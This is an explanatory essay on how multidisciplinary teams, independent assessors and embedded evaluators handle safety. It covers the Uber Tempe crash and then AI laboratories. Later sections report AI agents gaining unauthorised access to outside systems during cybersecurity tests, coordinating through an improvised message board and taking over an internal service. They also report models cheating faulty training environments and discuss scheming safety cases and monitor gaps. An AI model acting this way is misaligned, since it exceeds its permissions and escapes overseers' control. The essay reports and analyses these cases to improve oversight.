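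This problem is worse in safety work because the best results can be invisible. If the researcher persuades the team to move an alert that would have appeared beneath a map, the accident doesn't happen and there may be nothing to publish. The 2025 report recommends that promotion committees give credit for different authorship roles, articles in interdisciplinary journals and contributions to the research process. For a safety team, a contribution to the process could be a documented design change.

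The 2015 report asked universities to develop criteria for crediting team-based work. Ten years later, the National Academies found that recognition of the problem was growing, but concluded that policies on promotion, authorship and shared costs still appeared to discourage people from joining science teams.

Van Teijlingen, Regmi and Farrington, who work in health research and psychology, suggest in a short opinion piece that public health is more used to collaboration because it is traditionally less concerned with theory and more with solutions. They add that collaboration isn't easy even there, since colleagues may disagree about what counts as sound research. The career problem also exists in companies, where an engineer whose bonus depends on new features has little reason to spend a week helping a clinician understand a test.

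### The death in Tempe

How a team is organised can matter as much as what its members know, as a fatal crash in Arizona shows. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the causes of the crash.

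The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber's car was travelling at 45 miles per hour and detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At that speed, a car covers about 110 metres in that time. The software tracked her but never classified her correctly as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what Uber had designed the braking to handle. The design did not allow emergency braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact, and relied on the human operator to intervene.

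The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's unit had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also listed two other contributing factors: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

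The unit lacked staff with a background in safety management. According to Fortune (2019), it also had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, and less than five months before the crash it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it.

Several of these decisions affect the same risk, but different specialists would normally assess them. A vehicle engineer can judge the brakes, and a human factors specialist can judge how long one person can watch a road with nothing to do. With invented numbers, suppose the software mishandles one encounter in 100, Volvo's brakes fail to prevent a collision in four of every ten such cases, and the operator fails to react in one of every ten. If these failures are independent, the chance of a collision is

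0.01 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.0004

or 4 in 10,000 encounters. Switching off Volvo's brakes raises this to 10 in 10,000. If a lone operator fails to react three times in ten instead of once, that change alone raises it to 12 in 10,000. Both changes together raise it to 30 in 10,000, which is seven and a half times the original risk. Each specialist might consider their own change tolerable, so somebody has to be responsible for assessing the combination.

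The Truth About Cars' *Uber Establishes Oversight Board for Self-driving Development* (2019) reports that an Uber manager, Robbie Miller, emailed his superiors shortly before the crash, writing that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and expressing doubts about whether the operators were ready. This brief account on a motoring site doesn't cover what his superiors did next. If it is accurate, fear of speaking up was not the main obstacle, since Miller had already raised his concerns. The outcome depended on whether anyone who read the email had both the duty to investigate and the power to take cars off the road.

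### What Uber changed

Uber (2020) listed 15 changes in a letter to two members of Congress. Several correspond closely to the problems that investigators and journalists had identified:

| Before the crash | Change that Uber reported |
|---|---|
| One operator in each car | Two operators, each driving for at most four hours a day |
| Ineffective oversight of operators | A camera that detects distraction, sounds an alert and notifies a remote team |
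| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Volvo's braking modified to work alongside Uber's system |
| No standalone safety division | An operational safety team within an independent System Safety team |
| No formal safety plan | A published framework for a safety case |
| Inadequate risk assessment | A formal process for requesting and approving road tests |

Uber also raised the technical competence required of its operators, involved them more in development, and aimed for them to spend about half their working time outside the car. An operator who has spent a night watching the software hesitate at crossings knows something that an engineer may not see in a summary of the data. The new role gives operators a regular chance to explain what they have seen to the engineers. The letter contains no count of hazards found this way.

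Uber adopted an aviation-style safety management system after the NTSB's recommendations, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. In such a system, senior management directs how risk is managed across the whole company, including outside engineering.

There is some evidence that the technical changes made testing safer. The NTSB concluded that making Volvo's warning and braking systems available again reduced the risk of testing. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But the engineers knew about this case when they improved the software, so the result is only weak evidence of how it would handle situations they had not yet met.

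The organisational changes are much harder to assess. Uber made them at about the same time as it changed the software, the brakes and the number of operators, so even a fall in accidents would not show which change was responsible.

### Who can stop a release

A team should decide who can stop a release before anyone wants to stop one. If every member has a veto, a call handler who knows that an alert is hard to see can prevent a dangerous launch. But vetoes can also block acceptable releases. If each member wrongly objects to one in 20, independently of the others, a team of five would block about 23% of acceptable releases and a team of 12 about 46%. Some of the blocked releases might correct hazards in the version already in use.

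A majority vote has the opposite weakness. If only the call handler has seen the alert on a real screen, the other seven members can outvote the one person who knows about the problem. A reasonable compromise is to let any member pause a release for a few days, after which a named person decides whether it goes ahead and writes down why. A manager could easily overrule every objection, but others could at least notice this from the written reasons.

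Teams also need to handle disagreements differently depending on the cause. If an engineer and a clinician disagree about how often the model fails on bad phone lines, they can test it. If they agree on the failure rate but disagree about whether it is tolerable, more tests won't help, and someone has to decide on behalf of the people who bear the risk.

That decision amounts to accepting the remaining risk. Whoever makes it should be senior enough to fund a correction or delay the launch, since someone without that authority can only approve it. They should also have little to gain personally from an early release. For example, a product manager whose promotion depends on the launch date would benefit from releasing early while callers bore the risk.

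The NHS guidance is less clear about people's authority than about their tasks. Health Education England describes a fictional team that develops and introduces an AI for prioritising chest X-rays. The team has eight roles, including a radiology consultant, a data scientist, a clinical safety officer and specialists in information technology and information governance. The business manager assesses risks to the service, the consultant assesses clinical risks, and the safety officer carries out a separate clinical safety review and risk assessment. The example does not specify who decides if they disagree, or who can stop the launch.

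The decision to stop the product might well fall to the digital transformation lead, who oversees the team. But that person also commissions the supplier, manages its contract and argues for the team's funding, so they would be stopping a project they had championed. The guidance presents the example only as an illustration, so a real hospital could give the decision to someone else, such as a medical director with no part in the purchase.

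The guidance also cites an earlier NHS review in support of teams without a hierarchy, whose members have "equal status and responsibility". Equal status helps the team look for hazards, because a junior nurse may know more than a consultant about how staff use a pump. It is less helpful for the final decision, because if eight people are equally responsible for accepting a risk, each can assume somebody else has thought it through.

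### Members and independent assessors

Even a well-organised team can become attached to its own work. A clinician who has spent two years improving an alert knows its weaknesses better than any outsider and can raise them early, when changes are easier to make, but may find it hard to conclude that the alert should never go live. An outside assessor has less to lose from that conclusion, but usually arrives after the main decisions have been made and depends on the team for information.

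The roles can easily merge, as they do in the fictional X-ray team, whose lead data scientist helps to create the model, oversees its validation, assesses its regulatory compliance and monitors it after launch. The guidance calls for validation on external data, which can reveal that a model works only at the hospital where the team developed it, but not that the team made a mistake in the question it was built to answer. If the data scientist wrongly left an urgent condition out of the categories, the model, the validation and the monitoring could all omit it.

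Uber tried to combine inside knowledge with independence in two ways. The first was its System Safety team, which Uber calls independent. Its members worked at the company and could follow development closely. But according to the letter, part of the team was also responsible for training the operators, so that part could not independently assess whether the training was good enough.

The second was an outside board. VentureBeat (2019) reports that a law firm, LeClairRyan, reviewed the unit's safety culture after the crash and recommended that an external body examine the unit's policies and procedures. Uber set up a six-member board about a year after the firm's report. Its members included a former Boeing chief pilot for flight operations safety, the president of a transport association and an academic in mechanical engineering, according to Gardner Business Media.

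The board had useful experience from other industries, but it met quarterly and could only review and advise. If Uber changed its software a week after a meeting, the members might not hear about it for almost three months. Uber also said it would not publish the board's findings or recommendations. Confidentiality may have made employees more willing to show the members embarrassing evidence, but it also meant that nobody outside Uber and the board could check whether Uber had followed the advice.

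Uber was more open about its safety case framework. Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* reports that the company released the framework publicly and pledged to open it to peer review. Publication lets many more experts look for gaps in the argument, though a framework contains less than a complete safety case. For example, Uber's framework shows that the company intended to provide evidence about tired operators, but it doesn't include that evidence.

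### Bringing assessors in early

Teams can also involve outside assessors before the design is settled. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Manchester where robot developers met six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear power, railways and aviation. The participants discussed inspection robots for four settings. One of the robots was a small vehicle that photographs a room containing radioactive material.

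The assessors could explain what evidence they would want while the developers still had time to produce it. They asked for a systematic hazard analysis from the early stages of design, an explicit list of assumptions, and proof that human operators could intervene when necessary. They also wanted tests showing that the AI and the safety system were independent of each other. A developer who learns this at the start can build a separate emergency stop, which may avoid the need to redesign the robot just before launch.

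Early contact also carries a risk, because an assessor who recommends a design may later be reluctant to reject it. The workshop largely avoided this because it dealt with example robots and general expectations. In a real project, an assessor could similarly explain what a good argument needs and let the developers choose how to provide it. A different assessor could then examine the result.

Workshop feedback showed that participants were willing to design robots with assurance in mind from the start. Their willingness is weaker evidence for this approach than project results would be, particularly as the hosts run a research programme that promotes it. A stronger study would compare projects whose teams met their assessors early with similar projects whose teams met them late, and count the serious problems that remained at the final review.

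Organisations could also replace some team members periodically, so that newcomers question what the others take for granted. But this would lose some of the benefit that Cummings and Kiesler found when team members had worked together before. It probably makes more sense to keep the core of the team and give a newcomer a specific task, such as listing the hazards before reading the team's list. The newcomer's list would then be less likely to repeat the team's omissions.

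### Asking for collaboration or for a list of experts

Outside bodies can influence how a team works by asking it to show particular things. By the time of the NTSB's report, the federal road safety regulator had published three versions of its automated vehicle policy, but the NTSB found that the guidance gave no way to evaluate an automated driving system. Some states had written their own requirements, but Arizona's oversight was insufficient. Uber could therefore test on public roads even though its unit lacked staff with a safety management background.

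A requirement to employ such people would have dealt with part of the problem and been easy for an inspector to check, but it would not have ensured that anyone listened to them. The NHS guidance goes further by giving each specialist tasks at particular stages and recommending that the team share knowledge and set common objectives. It is still advice, and a hospital could fill all eight roles in the fictional example without those people ever discussing a hazard together.

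The regulators and assurance bodies at the Manchester workshop wanted the safety case to include evidence of collaboration with stakeholders. Abeywickrama and colleagues report this as a view from the discussion, not a legal duty, and they don't define what would count as evidence. So one assessor might accept minutes of a meeting, while another might want to know what the developers had changed as a result.

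The National Academies' 2015 recommendations would have research funders require applicants to submit a collaboration plan and, for interdisciplinary projects, to specify how they will integrate the different perspectives and methods throughout the project. The 2025 report would add an evaluation plan, with regular reviews, that covers both how the team works together and what it produces.

An organisation that approves AI-enabled systems could adapt this by asking when each specialist joined, how many paid hours they had, which data they could see and who could overrule them. It could also ask, for each specialist, for one example of a decision that changed because of them. Teams might learn to prepare good examples, as they do good lists of names, so an assessor could check an example with the nurse or operator concerned, who would know whether the change had happened.

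## Multi-disciplinary safety work at AI laboratories

An assessor checking an ambulance alert can ask the call handlers who use it. But general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are used in many settings. One person may use a model to summarise a contract while another asks it about a virus, so a safety team can't draw one workflow diagram and apply guidewords to every step.

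Developers can instead start with kinds of severe harm and test whether the model could contribute to them. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, sets capability thresholds for three kinds of risk: misuse, machine-learning research and development, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. These categories help a company decide which specialists it needs, but a company that treats them separately can miss hazards that combine them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that the framework does not cover misuse and misalignment in combination. Specialists could overlook the case of a malicious user with a misaligned model if those working on misuse assume that the model does what its user wants and those working on misalignment assume that the user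 means well.

Many of the relevant specialists work outside the company. Knowledge of nuclear weapons, for instance, sits mostly within governments. Anthropic, which develops Claude, worked on nuclear safeguards with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories, combining the government's nuclear knowledge with its own technical skills. Some of what each side knows may be secret. If a government scientist can tell the engineers that an answer is dangerous but not why, the engineers will find it harder to recognise other dangerous answers.

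### Who takes part, and who decides on a release

Anthropic groups its main safety goals under security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, and writes that many of them will need people from many departments to coordinate. According to its page on voluntary commitments, outside subject experts give feedback on how it identifies risks, independent organisations carry out additional tests, and other outside experts join in-depth testing on policy topics. A biologist in one of these roles can influence which dangers the company tests for without necessarily having a vote on the release.

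In its August 2026 report on a security incident, OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group as an internal group of safety leaders from different functions. The group assesses what the most advanced models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security practices. To judge the group's influence, an outsider would need to know how often the leadership has rejected its advice.

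Google DeepMind's framework allows an external release only after the company has assessed the model's capabilities and found them acceptable. But Barrett and colleagues could not tell from the published documents whether the safety case they reviewed had contributed to the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise.

Specialists can have more direct authority over a model's training. Anthropic trains its models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which set tasks and reward success. If an environment is faulty, the model can earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by that spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. While the monitoring and quality teams rebuilt the underlying software, the company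 asked the people who had built the environments to test and repair them. It also rebuilt its review process. The company flagged over 10% of the environments in use and removed them until someone had fixed them.

Automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is making warnings harder to dismiss and expects that working more closely with the people who build the environments will make the warnings more accurate. This collaboration seems sensible because a reviewer may recognise a typical way of cheating without knowing what the task should teach, while the builder knows the task but has a reason to want the environment back in use.

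### Repeated testing with government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models. Both have worked repeatedly with Anthropic and OpenAI on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Both companies published accounts of this work in September 2025.

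OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a CAISI team with expertise in both cybersecurity and the security of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its staff understand how the product worked, and later tested the released version. They found two weaknesses that at first seemed useless to an attacker, and that a cybersecurity specialist on a short visit might have recorded as harmless. They then analysed the weaknesses further, drawing on both fields, and showed that an attacker could exploit them. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

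In May 2025, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the work continued through two product releases that summer. Its team combined knowledge of biological threats with experience of attacking AI systems. The team tested prototypes of the safeguards, then tested them again after OpenAI had strengthened them. The institute and OpenAI met about once a week. OpenAI prepared special versions of the system based on the testers' findings, so the testers could examine a more specific question in each round.

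The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led engineers to change the product, while others led the company to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain the software that detects dangerous requests. These corrections require different skills, and a tester who left after reporting the problems would not have learned whether the corrections worked.

Anthropic's collaboration with the institutes began as consultation and became a continuing partnership. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. The institutes and Anthropic were in daily contact during critical phases. One discovery led Anthropic to redesign the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking a single attack. Anthropic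 concludes that single evaluations are useful, but people who come to know a system well can find more complex weaknesses.

The institutes have published much less about these projects than the companies have. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped the testers. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), mentions concrete security improvements, and both institutes direct readers to the companies' posts. OpenAI also reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger after the work. UK AISI was well placed to judge this, but it was assessing the result of its own advice.

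Continued access probably helped, but these accounts don't show how much, because the testers had better information as well as more time than a single test would have allowed. OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal policy guidance, versions of models with some restrictions removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. A team with all of this might find a great deal in one intensive week. To separate the effects, a company could give two equally skilled teams the same documents and total hours, and have one team work in a single block and the other return after each round of corrections.

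Both collaborations were voluntary, and neither company describes giving the institutes the power to delay a release. The institutes could still influence a product before its release, because the engineers were already fixing the problems the institutes found.

### Six outside reviewers and one safety case

Barrett and colleagues had far less access when they reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft at the end. Otherwise they worked from published documents.

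The safety case concerns scheming, in which a misaligned model pursues its aims in secret. DeepMind's argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests indicate that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both parts are true, the model cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned. A reviewer can challenge either the theory about what harm requires or the tests, and each challenge needs different knowledge. Accident investigators may know how organisations fail without anyone using much stealth. People who build AI evaluations are better placed to judge whether a low test score proves that the model lacks an ability.

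The six reviewers had experience in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, and some had never worked on a safety case before. The paper describes their expertise but not how they were selected. For future reviews, it recommends first appointing the most experienced person as leader, who then chooses members to suit the claims in the case. Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, a combined total of roughly four months of full-time work.

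The reviewers began by studying the review method together so that they had a common vocabulary. Each then read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, which prevented the first confident speaker from influencing everyone else. Many of the problems the team later examined in detail were already in somebody's notes. Contributions were still unequal at this stage, because reviewers with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance found problems more readily.

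The team used the notes again at the end, when it compared them with its finished analysis and found a few significant doubts that nobody had followed up. One was that the safety case treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, although a model might be able to do it partly. Without the notes, the team could easily have forgotten these doubts once it had settled on its main topics.

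After the first reading, the team divided the work according to members' backgrounds. Two reviewers checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. The team brainstormed possible routes to harm as a group and developed four of them. It also built three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

The reviewers combined their judgements mainly through discussion and did not average their scores. Two of them weighed the test evidence by asking how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They reported the answers in words because the probabilities were highly subjective and many of the tests overlapped. They thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the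 dangerous abilities in real use. They found the exercise a good way to make themselves examine the evidence from several angles, though its outputs were not directly useful.

The review found problems with the scope of the case as well as the evidence. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of over $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. Reviewers can't judge how dangerous a model's deployment is from tests of the model alone if they don't know which systems it can reach.

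The reviewers used two accidents to challenge the theory about stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither accident required secrecy, because ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change.

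CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could reply that both cases were accidents, whereas its argument is about deliberate deception. But its main claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, and a misaligned model with access to an important system might cause such harm through one change that nobody checks properly.

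The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's tendency to look for evidence that it was safe. This approach is good for finding gaps but not necessarily for judging how serious each one is. The reviewers also applied the standards for a release decision to a document that may have been research, and they acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field and not only DeepMind's work. No other team reviewed the same case in a different way, so we can't tell from the paper how much the mix of professions or the solitary reading contributed.

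Time is another difficulty. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months. A three-month review that began on the day of publication would finish with one month left. Barrett and colleagues suggest that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing information before doing more work. A company in a hurry could start the same way, by asking several specialists to read a draft separately for a day or two while it still had time to answer them.

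### What the 2026 incidents reveal about communication

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems, including parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's report and an outside investigation appeared on 26 August. The report includes several occasions on which staff noticed related activity:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
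|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The agents' messaging continued |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a cybersecurity test and to the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and restricted its use |
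| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 19–20 July | Responders followed up a new alert and found a probable link to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

The Hugging Face breach took place between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signals and failed to act on others. The report itself is more cautious but accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

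The responders knew about the message board on 27 June. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the board, and of the significance of the agents' communication, when they were dealing with a related problem on 5 and 6 July. OpenAI does not explain why the information had not reached them. The responders may have mentioned the board in a document that no leader read, or thought it unimportant. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone was afraid to speak.

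OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour in the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages between agents. It also found that its security controls needed strengthening. It does not blame poor teamwork, and discusses coordination mainly as something to improve in the response. The company writes that recognising such behaviour can take expertise from its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams. It plans to specify which of these teams must join a response and who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

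A new rule also covers cases where staff are uncertain. If the safety, security and research teams receive a serious warning and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. In June, the on-call staff knew that the activity came from a test, which may have made it seem less alarming. Under the new rule, knowing this would not be enough to let the activity continue. The rule will sometimes stop harmless work, and if this happens often, staff may start to dismiss warnings too quickly, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did.

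The outside investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, adds little about communication between staff. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The findings about cooperation concern these agents rather than the people supervising them. METR also did not examine how OpenAI conducted its own investigation or whether the corrections OpenAI planned were adequate.

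On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside contractor's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security, and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It does not blame a breakdown in communication with the contractor, and its August post does not describe what the two organisations had told each other about the network settings.

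The post does identify a gap in monitoring where the organisations' work met. Anthropic had expanded its monitoring of AI agents inside the company but had left evaluations out, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

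Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to check the network settings and confirm that the task is possible before a test. The prompt should state what the model may and may not do, and a monitor with the same limits should alert a person if the model exceeds them. These steps give the company and the contractor a shared written description of the test. They also require someone to compare that description with the real environment, which neither organisation can do by reading the prompt.

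Government testers can have similar problems. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator works inside the company but for another organisation. In early October it was still too soon to judge the results of these pledges, but METR's investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of what embedded evaluators can offer.

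OpenAI first invited two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to work at its offices for two days. It invited them back after they raised questions about how it had selected the data, and again after they pointed out that the records were incomplete. They spent six days there in total and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. On the third visit, they learned that a term in the agents' messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was an agent's name. If the investigation had ended after two days, the mistake might have reached the published report.

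Preparing for an outside visit can also make a company look more carefully at its own records. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records for cases in which a model might have reached the internet. While collecting material for METR in August, it found a set of records that the search had missed. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

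The company has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended if both agree. METR will have access to records from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with its investigators. These terms are much broader than those of a two-day visit, but the investigation still concerns past events, whereas an evaluator present during development could question a test before it began.

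According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would have to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the company's corrections would address the cause. There were so many records at OpenAI that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it.

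One objection to embedding is that confidentiality limits what everyone else can learn. METR gave OpenAI a private report with over 100 extracts from the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. Companies have legitimate secrets, and publishing every detail of an attack could help someone repeat it. But researchers who doubt METR's interpretation cannot examine the missing extracts.

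An embedded evaluator also depends on the host for access. METR was at OpenAI by invitation, unlike the NTSB, which investigated Uber's fatal crash as a federal agency. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's estimate. It acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies and that it knew a critical report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

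A longer stay could make this dependence worse, and it brings the usual conflict between membership and independence. A company could reduce the dependence by agreeing in advance how long the evaluator will stay and which records they can see, so that they do not lose access after an unwelcome finding.

The most serious objection may be OpenAI's control over publication. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work, which METR was free to describe from the start. It also suggested changes to the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some of them. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so it could not check the company's account against its own findings.

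The two organisations did agree on one useful safeguard. On the first page of its report, METR states whether OpenAI removed anything important to the conclusions without this being noted in the text, and METR said it had not. Readers can't verify this, but a company that wanted to hide an important finding would have to delete the paragraph and also persuade the evaluator to sign a false statement. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* already asks outside evaluators to disclose which system they tested, what tools it could use and how they checked the results. Reports by embedded evaluators should also disclose who set the scope, who paid and who could change the text.
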